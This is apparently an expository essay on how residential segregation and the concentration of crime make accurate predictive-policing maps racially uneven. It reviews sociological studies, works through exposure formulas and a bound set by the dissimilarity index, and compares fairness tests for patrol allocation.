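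In 1950, 86 percent of metropolitan Black-White segregation was between neighborhoods within central cities. By 2020 that share had fallen to 38 percent, and another 14 percent was between neighborhoods within suburban communities. The rest was between communities, with 16 percent between central cities and their suburbs and 33 percent between suburban communities. (The percentages add up to more than 100 because of rounding.) Nearly half of metropolitan segregation would therefore remain even if every city and suburb were perfectly integrated internally.

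Segregation between communities fell from 1990 to 2020, and its share of the total grew mainly because segregation within communities fell faster. Total H fell from 0.55 to 0.39 over the period. Multiplying by the shares gives a fall from about 0.33 to 0.20 within communities and from about 0.22 to 0.19 between them. Lichter, Parisi and Taquino, in *Toward a New Macro-Segregation?*, reported instead that segregation between communities rose from 1990 to 2010. They drew the line between city and suburb differently, counting only the first city in a metropolitan area's name as its center, so that St. Paul, for example, became a suburb of Minneapolis.

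Neighborhoods on either side of a municipal border might have differed in racial makeup even without it, so Monarrez and Schönholzer looked at blocks close to local boundaries and tested for a sudden change at the line. On average, the Black share of residents jumped by 3.5 percentage points at a municipal border, and by 5.4 points where the border also separated school districts. The jump was far larger between Detroit and Grosse Pointe, where the researchers say the boundary's history shows an intention to separate the races.

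### What one department's map can show

A city police department normally maps only its own territory, so its predictions can reflect only the segregation inside the city limits. Detroit and Chicago have similar levels of segregation across their metropolitan areas, but Monarrez and Schönholzer found that the segregation is largely between school districts in Detroit and mostly within them in Chicago. In both cities, the main school district largely follows the city limits. A map of Chicago can therefore show much of the segregation in its metropolitan area, while a map of Detroit leaves out the suburbs where many of the area's White residents live.

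The national share of just under half is only a rough guide to how much segregation police maps miss. Carlson and colleagues counted named but unincorporated communities as separate places, but one county sheriff may police several of them. The sheriff's map could then show segregation that the study counted as lying between communities.

Large cities still have substantial segregation within their borders. Using block groups, Carlson and colleagues estimated an average dissimilarity index (D) within central cities of 0.62 in 2020, down from 0.86 in 1960. Regional averages ranged from 0.51 in the West to 0.68 in the Northeast. In such cities, choosing which neighborhoods to patrol can easily produce a large racial disparity.

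A small municipality may have little segregation within its borders because one group has left. Social Work Today reported that Ferguson, Missouri, a suburb of St. Louis, went from about 25 to 67 percent Black in twenty years. Segregation between Ferguson's neighborhoods fell, but only because White residents moved to suburbs farther out. A police map of Ferguson alone would have become less able to show a racial disparity, even though Black and White residents still lived apart, now in separate suburbs.

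In the extreme case, nearly everyone in a municipality is of one race. Suppose Oakfield and Ashfield are neighboring towns of 10,000 people each, Oakfield 95 percent Black and Ashfield 95 percent White. Oakfield's police use forecasting software, and the cells it flags hold a tenth of the town's Black residents and a tenth of its White residents, so there is no racial disparity within the town. But if Ashfield's police do not use such software, 9.5 percent of the two towns' Black residents live in flagged cells, compared with 0.5 percent of their White residents. An audit of Oakfield's software would miss this disparity, because it comes from which town uses the software rather than which cells the software flags.

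If Ashfield did adopt the software, its exposure figures could be erratic. If its 500 Black residents all lived in one apartment complex within a single cell, Black exposure would be 100 percent when the software flagged that cell and zero otherwise.

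## Why crime hot spots often lie in segregated neighborhoods

Segregation makes a crime map racially uneven when Black and White neighborhoods have different amounts of crime, as they do in large American cities. If the amounts were equal, software would flag cells in both about equally often. In *Race, Residence, and Violent Crime*, Peterson and Krivo (2009) compared 8,286 census tracts in 87 cities, using police reports of murder and robbery from 1999 to 2001. They classed a tract as White, Black or Latino if that group made up at least 70 percent of its residents, and as integrated if the mix was more even.

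| Type of tract | Poverty | Joblessness | Foreign-born | Murders and robberies per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.6% | 23.5% | 8.8% | 2.0 |
| Black | 31.7% | 47.8% | 2.8% | 10.0 |
| Latino | 28.9% | 47.1% | 47.9% | 4.9 |
| Integrated | 17.9% | 32.4% | 21.3% | 4.8 |

Many sociologists attribute the difference in crime between Black and White neighborhoods to segregation, which concentrates poverty and joblessness in Black neighborhoods. In their account, these hardships weaken residents' ability to keep order, which raises violence. Local features such as shops and vacant buildings then determine which streets become hot spots. Most of the evidence for this explanation concerns violent crime, but police in Los Angeles used PredPol to target property crimes.

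### How segregation concentrates disadvantage

In a hypothetical city, half of the residents are Black and half are White, and 30 percent of the Black residents and 10 percent of the White residents are poor. If both groups were spread evenly across the city, every neighborhood would have a poverty rate of 20 percent. Complete segregation would raise the rate to 30 percent in Black neighborhoods and lower it to 10 percent in White ones, without changing anyone's income. Massey and Denton made this argument in *American Apartheid* (1993). Better-off households of each race also tend to live apart from poorer ones, which pushes the rate in some Black neighborhoods well above 30 percent.

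Real cities look more like the segregated version. In Peterson and Krivo's data, 93 percent of White tracts had a poverty rate of 20 percent or less, compared with 22 percent of Black tracts. A quarter of Black tracts had a rate of 40 percent or more, compared with 1 percent of White tracts.

The National Academies' *Reducing Racial Inequality in Crime and Justice* (2023) cites research showing that Black people who are not poor live, on average, in neighborhoods with more poverty than poor White people do. A middle-class Black family is therefore more likely than a middle-class White family to live near the conditions that raise violence, and near the areas that crime maps mark as hot spots.

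### How disadvantage raises violence

Much crime prevention on a street is informal. Neighbors recognize one another, break up fights between teenagers, and complain to the landlord or the city about an empty building. Sociologists call this capacity to act together collective efficacy. It is harder to sustain where many people are out of work, tenants move often, and churches, clubs and businesses have closed.

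Peterson and Krivo describe other ways disadvantage can raise violence. People who expect to be attacked may carry weapons or act tough, which makes arguments more dangerous. Police may respond slowly or not at all. Money for repairs is also scarcer in Black neighborhoods. In 2000, lenders issued an average of about $22 million in home loans per White tract and about $5 million per Black tract. Without such loans, buildings deteriorate, and buyers and businesses go elsewhere.

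The link between disadvantage and violence is one of the most consistent findings, appearing in cities as different as Atlanta, El Paso and Seattle. The reasons are less certain. According to the National Academies report, American neighborhoods with more collective efficacy usually have less violence, but it is hard to establish which causes which. Results from Australia, the Netherlands and Latin America vary more.

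In 1995 the sociologists Robert Sampson and William Julius Wilson proposed that these conditions raise crime whatever the race of the residents. On this view, now known as the racial invariance thesis, Black neighborhoods have more violence because far more of them are severely disadvantaged, not because race directly causes violence, and an equally disadvantaged White neighborhood would have about as much.

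The thesis is hard to test because hardly any White neighborhoods are comparably disadvantaged. In Chicago in the 1940s, Shaw and McKay found that delinquency varied widely between neighborhoods among both Black and White boys, but they could not find White neighborhoods comparable to the Black ones. More than 80 years later, the National Academies report says that the most deprived urban areas where White people live are considerably better off than the average Black community. It finds considerable evidence that disadvantage affects crime similarly across racial groups, but notes that some studies disagree.

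### Violence and segregation in 79 cities

Krivo, Peterson and Kuhl (2009), in *Segregation, Racial Structure, and Neighborhood Violent Crime*, studied neighborhoods together with the cities around them, using data on 7,622 tracts in 79 cities with more than 100,000 residents. They counted homicides, rapes and robberies reported to police from 1999 to 2001, which averaged 4.95 a year per 1,000 residents. Robberies accounted for 4.29 of these, so "violence" in this study mostly means robbery. They left out aggravated assault because many cities' records of it were poor.

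They measured segregation between Black and White residents with the dissimilarity index (D), calculated from tracts within each city. Neighborhoods in more segregated cities had much more violence:

| Segregation of the city | D | Violent crimes per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Low | below 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.6 | 4.2 |
| High | above 0.6 | 6.1 |

More segregated cities may differ in other ways that affect crime, so Krivo and colleagues used a statistical model to compare otherwise similar places. They accounted for each neighborhood's disadvantage, racial makeup, resident turnover, and shares of foreign-born residents and young men. They also accounted for each city's population, region, manufacturing jobs and several other traits. Neighborhoods in a city with a D ten points higher (0.6 instead of 0.5, for example) still had 12 percent more violence.

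At that rate, raising D from 0.2 to 0.7 would increase violence by about 75 percent, well short of the more than threefold difference between the low and high groups in the table. But the model holds neighborhood disadvantage constant, so the 12 percent leaves out any effect that segregation has by making particular neighborhoods more disadvantaged. If the proposed causal chain is right, the full effect of segregation is larger.

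Disadvantage had a stronger association with violence. The researchers combined six measures into an index of disadvantage: poverty, joblessness, low-wage work, families headed by women, and shortages of high school graduates and of professional workers. In a neighborhood with average disadvantage, an increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between tracts) was associated with 73 percent more violence. The effect shrank as disadvantage rose and was modest in the most disadvantaged neighborhoods.

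Segregation was also associated with more violence in White neighborhoods, by a similar percentage. Krivo and colleagues suggest that groups living apart have less reason to work together for better services, so problems that contribute to crime go unsolved across the city. But the percentages apply to rates of violence that were very different to begin with. In highly segregated cities, the model predicted between 1.2 and 2.9 violent crimes per 1,000 residents across the usual range of White neighborhoods, compared with 7.1 in the most disadvantaged Black neighborhoods.

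Some difference remained after all the adjustments. Compared with similar White neighborhoods, Black neighborhoods had about 35 percent more violence, mixed Black and Latino neighborhoods about 41 percent more, and integrated neighborhoods about 32 percent more. Peterson and Krivo's analysis of murder and robbery found a larger remaining gap. Black neighborhoods had 4.29 times the rate of White ones after adjustment for age structure and city traits, and 1.78 times the rate after further adjustment for turnover, home loans, immigration and disadvantage. Disadvantage accounted for most of the drop. Both analyses draw on the same data collection, so the difference between 35 percent and 78 percent shows how much the remaining gap depends on which crimes and adjustments researchers choose.

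This remainder is weak evidence against racial invariance because an index based on a single census misses factors such as family wealth, hardship in earlier generations and conditions in adjacent neighborhoods. Levy and colleagues, whose work the National Academies report describes, found that homicide also depends on poverty in the neighborhoods that residents visit and that visitors come from. Black neighborhoods were more than 35 times as likely as White ones to be poor themselves and connected to poor neighborhoods in both of these ways.

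The gap was almost as large for integrated neighborhoods as for Black neighborhoods, although residents of integrated neighborhoods were on average 46 percent White and only 19 percent Black. This also suggests that the remainder does not reflect something particular to Black residents.

### What railroad tracks reveal about cause and effect

Krivo and colleagues compared cities at one point in time, so their study cannot establish that segregation causes violence. Violence may cause segregation instead, if the households that can afford to leave dangerous neighborhoods do so and most of them are White. A factor missing from their model, such as decades of financial trouble in a city, could also increase both. The ideal experiment would assign segregation to cities at random, and nineteenth-century railroads provide a close approximation.

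Ananat, in *The Wrong Side(s) of the Tracks* (2011), used the fact that railroad tracks make convenient boundaries between neighborhoods. Companies had laid most of the tracks in northern cities before the First World War. Between 1910 and 1970, about 6 million Black Americans moved to northern and western cities. Where tracks had already cut a city into many parts, it was easier to confine the newcomers to some of them. Ananat measured this with a railroad division index:

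RDI = 1 − Σ (aᵢ/A)²

Here aᵢ is the area of each part of the city marked off by the tracks, and A is the city's total area. If tracks divide a city into four equal parts, the index is 1 − 4 × (¼)² = 0.75. Another city might have just as much track, but with the lines side by side near one edge, leaving 90 percent of its area in one part and 10 percent in the other. Its index is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. The first city would probably become more segregated, for reasons unrelated to its later crime.

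In Ananat's data, the isolation index was twice as high in cities with above-median railroad division as in the rest. Segregation increased poverty among Black residents and reduced it among White residents. *The Effects of Racial Segregation on Intergenerational Mobility*, a later study using the same method, found that segregation reduced upward economic mobility for Black children at every income level and for White children from low-income households. Both results support the first link in the chain, from segregation to disadvantage.

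Cox, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Black Lives*, applied the method to homicide in northern metropolitan areas from 1970 to 2010. They estimated each area's segregation from its railroad layout and total length of track, then tested whether areas with higher predicted segregation had more homicides. Using predicted rather than actual segregation excludes any effect of recent crime on segregation, because a murder in 1990 cannot change where a company laid track a century earlier.

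In 1990, an increase in D of about 0.14 raised homicides of non-white people by 88 percent, or about 14 deaths in a metropolitan area. Moving from the most segregated quarter of areas (a D of 0.69) to the least segregated quarter (0.46) would have prevented about 23 deaths. Cox and colleagues found this effect in every census year they examined, though it was smaller after 1990. They found no effect on White victims.

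Two checks support a causal interpretation. Railroad division was unrelated to homicide rates in 1910, before most of the migration, so the divided cities were not already more violent. It was also unrelated to later suicide rates, which might have differed if the divided cities had been worse places to live in every respect.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The estimates are imprecise because railroad layout predicted segregation only somewhat better than the usual minimum for this method (an F-statistic of 13.5, against a threshold of 10). They are also valid only if the layout affects homicide solely through segregation, which would not be true if, for instance, tracks made it harder for people to reach jobs regardless of who lived on each side. The results may not apply to the South or West.

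The finding for White victims seems to conflict with that of Krivo and colleagues, who found more violence in the White neighborhoods of segregated cities. Both findings could be right, because Krivo and colleagues measured mostly robberies, by neighborhood, while Cox and colleagues measured homicides, by the race of the victim. But Cox and colleagues' railroad study is better designed to separate cause from coincidence, so the evidence that segregation endangers everyone is weaker than the evidence that it endangers Black residents.

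Cox and colleagues also looked for the reason, and found that segregated areas collected less tax revenue and employed fewer police officers per resident. Indiana University's *Measures of Segregation and Homicides* (2025), a brief on the same research, reports that these areas also spent about $700 less per student on schools for each standard deviation of segregation. The 2022 draft attributed 56 percent of the effect on non-white homicides to smaller police forces. That figure is much less certain than the main result because it depends on another team's estimate of how many homicides extra officers prevent. The draft called the lack of public services the likely driver. The abstract of the published version, Cox, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), doesn't repeat that phrase, but it reports the lower spending and still connects a shrinking tax base to higher crime.

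None of this evidence shows where in a metropolitan area the crimes occur. The railroad study supports the claim that segregation raises deadly violence, but it cannot explain why a robbery hot spot forms on one block and not the next.

### Opportunity on the street

Researchers who study crime at small places usually explain hot spots by opportunity. A crime needs someone willing to commit it, a suitable target, and no one around who is likely to step in. Some streets bring these together more often than others. A bar fills the sidewalk with drunk customers late at night, and an abandoned house has no owner watching the street.

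Brunson, Vélez and Tapia (2024), in *A race-centered critique of place-based research and policing*, review several tests of this idea:

- In Seattle, Weisburd and colleagues found that the numbers of employees and residents on a street segment helped predict its crime, as opportunity theory would suggest. Property values and physical disorder also mattered. Racial heterogeneity, meaning how mixed the residents were, did not.
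- In Indianapolis, Connealy found that street segments with high crime were more likely to have apartment complexes and small shops. They were also more likely to lie in disadvantaged blocks, and disadvantage made a difference beyond the buildings themselves.
- In San Antonio, Tillyer and colleagues found more violent and drug crime on blocks in disadvantaged areas than on other blocks. A block's vulnerability to crime also increased when the surrounding neighborhood offered more opportunities for crime.

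Street features and neighborhood conditions can combine in two ways. A late-night store might add the same number of crimes to any street, say four a year, whether the neighborhood is rich or poor. Or it might double the crime already there. A quiet street with two crimes a year would then have four, probably too few for a forecasting model to flag, while a street with eight would have sixteen and might become a hot spot. The San Antonio results fit the second pattern better, and that pattern would help explain why similar stores end up in flagged cells in some neighborhoods but not in others.

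Brunson and colleagues argue that opportunity theory doesn't address where the opportunities come from. In their account, race and segregation influence which streets have neglectful landlords, vacant houses and little political help in dealing with them. They cite research finding that neighborhoods graded "poor" on the 1930s redlining maps had more violence and burglary about 70 years later. They also cite a Baltimore study, one of the few to examine who lives at hot spots, which found that residents there were much more likely to be Black and disadvantaged than residents of streets with little crime.

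The Seattle result does not refute them. An entirely Black street and an entirely White one are equally unmixed, so a measure of heterogeneity gives both the same score. Property values, which did predict crime, may reflect segregation. If they do, race will explain little additional variation in crime in a model that includes them.

Brunson and colleagues review existing research and propose an agenda for future work, but they report no new test and do not show how much of the difference between two particular streets comes from segregation. Segregation cannot explain much of the difference between neighboring streets whose residents have the same racial makeup. Opportunity explains those differences better. Segregation probably matters more for differences between larger areas, such as why some neighborhoods have so many high-crime corners. Differences between larger areas accounted for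 a third to a half of the variation in violent crime in Schnell, Braga and Piza's Chicago study.

The two explanations lead to different remedies. A city that attributes crime to opportunity might light a parking lot or make a landlord board up a building. Brunson and colleagues cite evidence that crime falls when cities intervene at problem properties, so such measures can work even if segregation helped create the problem. The researchers want police to be effective and fair in neighborhoods that need protection, and do not call for less policing.

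### Where the overlap fails

Many hot spots have little to do with segregated housing. Downtown streets, such as the one next to Macy's in New York, offer many opportunities for crime because they draw crowds from all over the city. Crime rates per resident can be very misleading in such places. A tract with 500 residents and 100 robberies a year has a rate of 200 per 1,000 residents, but if 50,000 people visit it each day, the risk to any one visitor is small.

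Segregation is less closely linked to property crime than to violent crime. Cox and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bjerk, who found that segregation increased robbery and aggravated assault but was unrelated to burglary, larceny or car theft. One possible reason is that disinvestment leaves less to steal. According to the National Academies report, disadvantage explains most, and sometimes all, of the difference in property crime between neighborhoods of different racial makeup.

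Forecasting software does not adjust for poverty before it ranks map cells, so a burglary map can also be racially uneven, even when disadvantage explains the gap between neighborhoods. But murder and robbery figures are a poor guide to how uneven it will be, and the degree may differ from city to city.

In Peterson and Krivo's table, Latino neighborhoods are almost as poor as Black neighborhoods and have nearly the same joblessness, but about half the rate of murder and robbery. After Krivo and colleagues' adjustments, Latino and White neighborhoods did not differ significantly in violence. Segregation between Latino and White residents had no detectable effect on violence.

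Immigration may be part of the reason. In the same model, each additional percentage point of foreign-born residents was associated with about 1 percent less violence, and nearly half of the residents of Latino neighborhoods were born abroad. Other suggested reasons include steadier employment and closer ties to local officials. But when Peterson and Krivo added immigration to their own comparison, the gap between Latino and White neighborhoods barely changed. They added it before accounting for disadvantage, and since many immigrant neighborhoods are poor, the two effects may have masked each other.

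Vélez and colleagues, cited in the National Academies report, found that neighborhoods with more Black residents had more violence on average, but that this relationship often disappeared in cities with favorable political conditions. They suggest that such conditions help residents organize against violence.

### An area's crime rate and its residents

The data do not support judging residents by their neighborhood's crime rate. Krivo and colleagues counted crimes by where they happened and had no information about who committed them. A robber may live across town, and one person may commit many robberies.

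Even the highest average in Peterson and Krivo's table implies very little about a typical resident. At ten murders and robberies per 1,000 residents a year, a tract of 4,000 people would have about 40. If a different resident committed each one alone, 99 percent of residents would have committed none. It is more likely that a few people committed most of them, which would make the share of residents involved even smaller. An officer who treats everyone in a flagged cell as a likely offender will therefore be wrong about nearly all of them.

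## How an accurate model produces racially uneven predictions

Arguments about predictive policing are mostly about whether crime records are biased. Wheeler (2018), in *New preprint*, called this question "a bit of a red herring" because hot spots would still tend to be in minority neighborhoods even if police used perfectly objective data, such as readings from gunshot sensors. The sensors are a poor example, since cities usually install them only in some neighborhoods, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

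Suppose a department's software correctly ranks every cell on its map by the true amount of crime, so errors in crime records don't affect the ranking. Any remaining racial disparity would come from where people live, where crime happens and how the department turns the ranking into patrols.

### Exposure in a segregated city

The formula for exposure, the share of a group's residents who live in flagged cells, is:

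E(g) = Σ aᵢ nᵢ(g) / N(g)

Here nᵢ(g) is the number of residents of group g in cell i, N(g) is the group's total in the city, and aᵢ is 1 if the software flags the cell and 0 if it doesn't. *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing* (Mohler, Raje and colleagues, 2018) averages the same formula over many days, so a cell that the software flags every other day counts as one half. It assumes that every flagged cell gets the same amount of patrol.

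Exposure doesn't measure what officers do when they arrive. *FiSH* (2021), which proposes a method for finding hot spots with a more diverse population, argues that extra patrols would probably bring more stop-and-frisk checks. If so, the more exposed group would bear more of that inconvenience.

An invented city has 100 cells with 1,000 residents each. The 20 cells in the east each have 800 Black and 200 White residents. The 80 cells in the west each have 50 Black and 950 White residents. The city therefore has 20,000 Black and 80,000 White residents. Its dissimilarity index (D) is 0.75, because 80 percent of the Black residents and 5 percent of the White residents live in the east.

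The software flags the five cells with the most crime. If four of them are in the east and one is in the west, they contain 4 × 800 + 50 = 3,250 Black residents, or 16.25 percent of all Black residents. They also contain 4 × 200 + 950 = 1,750 White residents, or 2.19 percent of all White residents. Black residents are therefore about seven times as likely as White residents to live in a flagged cell, even though the software's predictions are accurate.

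Changing either the housing or the location of the crime removes the disparity:

| City | Flagged cells in the east | Flagged cells in the west | Black exposure | White exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segregated, with most hot cells in the east | 4 | 1 | 16.25% | 2.19% |
| Fully mixed, with the same crime | 4 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Segregated, with most hot cells in the west | 1 | 4 | 5% | 5% |

In the fully mixed city, every cell has 200 Black and 800 White residents, which is 1 percent of each group. Any five cells therefore contain 5 percent of each group. In the last row, the city is as segregated as before, but the software flags one cell in twenty on both sides of town.

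Since this city has only two kinds of cell, a short formula gives the gap in exposure:

gap = D × (share of eastern cells flagged − share of western cells flagged)

With four hot cells in the east, the gap is 0.75 × (0.20 − 0.0125), or about 14 percentage points. The first factor measures segregation, and the second measures the overlap between crime and the mostly Black area. If either is zero, so is the gap. Real cities have many kinds of cell, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but a disparity in exposure still requires both segregation and overlap.

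*A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues, 2024) calls it "unsurprising" that some ethnic groups are overrepresented in hot spots, given that crime is concentrated and cities are segregated. Those two facts alone make some disparity likely, but not in any particular direction. If the five hot cells in the segregated city were placed at random, exposure would be equal 42 percent of the time, higher for White residents 32 percent of the time and higher for Black residents 26 percent of the time. A disparity in the same direction in city after city requires a lasting link between crime and mostly Black areas.

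The direction can also change within one city. In their simulations of Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues found that the PredPol model shifted officers toward Black neighborhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but toward White neighborhoods in most scenarios when it used all crimes. Residential segregation was the same in both cases. The simulated patrols also affected which crimes entered the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overlap, but it does suggest that D alone is a poor guide to what a map will look like.

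A group that lives more densely than others can be more likely to live in cells the software flags, even if the crime rate per resident is the same across the city. Software usually ranks cells by the number of crimes, and cells of equal area can have very different populations. If there are 20 crimes per 1,000 residents everywhere, a cell of apartment buildings with 2,000 residents will have 40 crimes and a cell of detached houses with 500 residents will have 10, so the software will flag the apartments. The Census Bureau's *Measures of Residential Segregation* treats the amount of land a group occupies as a separate dimension of segregation, called concentration.

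### The limit set by D

The gap in exposure between two groups can never exceed D, provided that D is calculated from the same cells. To see why, write the gap as a single sum over all cells:

gap = Σ aᵢ (bᵢ/B − wᵢ/W)

The term in brackets is the cell's share of the city's Black residents minus its share of the city's White residents. It is positive in cells where Black residents are overrepresented and negative or zero in the others. Since aᵢ can only be 0 or 1, the gap is largest when the software flags every cell where the term is positive and no cell where it is negative.

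Each group's shares add up to 100 percent, so the brackets add up to zero over the whole city. The positive brackets therefore add up to half the sum of all the brackets' absolute values, which is the definition of D. The same argument, with the groups reversed, applies to maps that mark mostly White areas.

In the example, each eastern cell has 4 percent of the Black residents and 0.25 percent of the White residents, a difference of 3.75 percentage points. Flagging all 20 would give a gap of 75 percentage points, which equals D.

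The proof also works if aᵢ is a fraction, such as the share of days on which police patrol a cell. *FairSHAP* (2025), a paper on fairness in machine learning, states the general result that, for any rule that scores each case from 0 to 1, the gap between two groups' average scores cannot exceed the "total variation distance" between the groups. When the only information about a person is the cell they live in, this distance is D.

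A D calculated from larger areas can be smaller than the gap in exposure. Suppose the 20 mostly Black cells were scattered around the city, and each census tract contained one of them and four mostly White cells. Every tract would have 1,000 Black and 4,000 White residents, so a D calculated from tracts would be zero. The gap could still be 14 points, because the software flags cells, not tracts.

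The actual gap is usually far below the limit because police can patrol only a few cells. In the example, the gap can be at most 5 × 3.75 = 18.75 points with five flagged cells, a quarter of D, and at most 3.75 points with one.

D does not limit the ratio in this way. Whether the software flags one eastern cell or all 20, Black residents are 16 times as exposed as White residents. Even a city with little segregation can have a high ratio. Suppose another city has the same population, and one of its cells has 900 Black and 100 White residents while the other 99 have identical populations. Its D is only 0.04. If the software flags just the unusual cell, exposure is 4.5 percent for Black residents and 0.125 percent for White residents, a ratio of 36.

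Some fairness rules use ratios. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) cites the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which every group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If a city applied this hiring rule to patrol exposure, the nearly integrated city would fail badly, even though more than 95 percent of its Black residents live outside the flagged cell. A ratio without the underlying percentages can therefore make a disparity sound larger than it is, and a gap in percentage points can make it sound smaller.

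### How a cutoff magnifies a modest difference

In a more realistic example, crime varies from cell to cell on both sides of the city. Suppose western cells average 100 crimes a year and eastern cells average 110, and the counts on each side follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. The averages then differ by half a standard deviation, which is a modest difference. A randomly chosen eastern cell would have more crime than a randomly chosen western cell only about 64 percent of the time.

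To flag 5 percent of all cells, the cutoff must be about 136 crimes. This cutoff is 1.78 standard deviations above the western average, so 3.75 percent of western cells (three of 80) exceed it. It is only 1.28 standard deviations above the eastern average, so 10 percent of eastern cells (two of 20) exceed it. Eastern cells have 10 percent more crime on average, but the software is 2.7 times as likely to flag them.

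A bell curve falls away faster the farther it is from its center, so the cutoff falls where the eastern curve is still fairly high and the western curve is already thin. A stricter cutoff raises the ratio between the shares of eastern and western cells flagged. With the same two curves, flagging the top 20 percent of all cells would include about 32 percent of eastern cells and 17 percent of western ones, a ratio of 1.9. Flagging the top 1 percent would include about 2.4 percent and 0.7 percent, a ratio of about 3.6. Forecasting software often uses a strict cutoff, since twenty boxes are a tiny part of most cities.

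Predictions can be uneven even when average risk is equal. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that risk can vary more within one group than within another with the same average. If both sides of the city averaged 100 crimes per cell, but the standard deviation was 30 in the east and 20 in the west, a 5 percent cutoff would select about 11 percent of eastern cells and 3.4 percent of western ones. The east would also have more unusually quiet cells, but these would not appear on the map.

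The size of this effect depends on assuming that crime follows a bell curve, but real crime is too concentrated for that. Suppose instead that the number of cells above a given crime level falls to a quarter each time the level doubles. Then 10 percent more crime in every eastern cell makes the software only 21 percent more likely to flag a given eastern cell, however strict the cutoff. The cutoff still magnifies the difference, but much less than in the bell-curve example. Working out the effect in a real city requires the actual distribution of crime across its cells.

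### Patrol in proportion to crime

A department could avoid the cutoff by dividing patrol time among cells in proportion to their crime. Officers cannot split a shift among hundreds of cells, but the software could choose a few at random each shift, with the odds set so that a cell with twice the crime is twice as likely to be chosen. Over a month, each cell's share of patrol time would roughly match its share of crime.

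The table compares the two methods when there are enough officers to cover five cells at a time. For proportional patrol, exposure is the average share of time that officers spend in a resident's cell. The rows for a modest difference use the two bell curves with averages of 100 and 110. The rows for a large difference use the earlier city with four hot cells in the east and one in the west, assuming 100 crimes a year in each hot cell and 10 in every other cell.

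| Difference in crime | Patrol method | Black exposure | White exposure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | Top five cells | 8.75% | 4.06% | 2.2 |
| Modest | In proportion to crime | 5.3% | 4.9% | 1.1 |
| Large | Top five cells | 16.25% | 2.19% | 7.4 |
| Large | In proportion to crime | 8.5% | 4.1% | 2.1 |

When the difference in crime is modest, allocating patrol in proportion to crime removes nearly all of the disparity, so almost all of it came from the cutoff. When the difference is large, the disparity shrinks, but Black residents still get about twice as much patrol as White residents because the average Black resident's cell has about 25 crimes a year and the average White resident's has 12.

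The cutoff appeals to police because it puts officers in the right cell for more crimes. In the city with the large difference, the top five cells have 500 of the 1,450 crimes, or 34 percent. If the same officers divided their time in proportion to crime, they would be in the right cell for only about 14 percent of crimes. But the cutoff also sends 80 percent of the patrols to the east, which has 39 percent of the crime. A department could therefore defend the map by saying that patrols go to the cells with the most crime, but it could not say that they are divided between the two sides of town in proportion to crime.

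### Which fairness tests the accurate map passes

Researchers have turned different ideas of fairness into mathematical tests. Most of the tests were designed for decisions about individuals, such as whether to grant a loan or release a defendant before trial, but they can be adapted to maps. In the city with the large difference in crime, the accurate software passes some and fails others:

| Test | What it requires | Top five cells | Patrol in proportion to crime |
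|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | The same exposure for each group | Fails | Fails |
| Equal calibration | The same forecast means the same amount of crime, whichever group a resident belongs to | Passes | Passes |
| Equal patrol per crime | The same ratio of patrol to crime in each group's neighborhoods | Fails | Passes |

Equal exposure is a version of what computer scientists call demographic parity. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) defines this as predictions that are independent of group membership. It also describes the drawback that a perfect predictor fails this test if the true outcome differs between groups. The accurate map fails for this reason. A department could pass the test only by skipping some cells that it knows have more crime than the ones it patrols.

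Demographic parity is the test that matters most in this debate. Einarsson and colleagues note that critics of place-based software usually complain about unequal patrols, and say they knew of no critical paper arguing that the software's error rates differ by race. Which test police ought to meet is a separate dispute that can't be settled mathematically.

Accurate software passes the calibration test automatically. If it forecasts 100 crimes for a cell, the cell has 100 crimes, and the forecast is equally accurate for the cell's Black and White residents.

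Calibrated scores can still be discriminatory. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants. It ignores income and credit history and judges everyone by the average default rate in their zip code. If Black and White applicants in the same zip code default equally often, the bank's scores are calibrated, but it can reject nearly all Black applicants by rejecting everyone in zip codes with high default rates.

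A crime map can do the same thing without any bad intent. Suppose the software has only the average for each side of town, which is 28 crimes per cell in the east and 11 in the west. These forecasts are calibrated, but the software will now put all five patrols in the east, in cells it can't tell apart. Black exposure rises from 16.25 to 20 percent, White exposure falls to 1.25 percent, and the patrolled cells together have an average of 140 crimes instead of 500. Better information about individual cells would reduce the disparity here and put patrols closer to crime, so accuracy and equal exposure don't always conflict.

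The test of equal patrol per crime comes from Semsar and colleagues, who compared each neighborhood's share of police with its share of crime. They also compared the average police share of Black and White neighborhoods directly, and different methods could do best on the two tests. Across their eight scenarios, PredPol had the smallest racial gap in police share in five and the smallest racial gap in police relative to crime in six.

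Other tests compare error rates. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced equalized odds, which requires a predictor to have the same rate of correct alarms and the same rate of false alarms in each group. A perfect predictor passes because it raises every correct alarm and no false ones. Crime-mapping software would be perfect in this sense only if it predicted exactly when each crime would happen. More realistically, perfect software would predict how much crime each cell has over a year, but the timing would still be partly luck.

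A cell with 100 crimes a year has at least one on about 24 percent of days, and a cell with 10 has at least one on about 2.7 percent of days. If police patrol the top five cells every day, then among residents whose cell has no crime that day, 13 percent of Black residents and 1.7 percent of White residents live in a patrolled cell and so experience a false alarm. Among residents whose cell does have a crime, the shares living in a patrolled cell are 63 percent and 17 percent. The map does not equalize either rate. Black residents get more unnecessary patrols, but they are also more likely to have officers nearby when a crime occurs.

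Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that differences in error rates between groups mostly reflect differences in underlying risk. When two groups have different distributions of risk, applying the same cutoff to both will usually produce different error rates, so the difference alone can't show that a decision-maker discriminated. They consider it fairer to treat people with similar risk alike. Their argument is harder to apply to patrols than to loans or bail, because a predictive policing model estimates risk for a map cell rather than a person. Two neighbors get the same patrols even if only one of them has ever committed a crime.

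### Why removing race from the inputs changes nothing

Corbett-Davies and Goel use the term "anti-classification" for the idea that a fair algorithm should not use race. The software in the example meets this standard because it ranks cells only by their true amount of crime. Prohibiting the use of race would therefore not change which five cells it flags.

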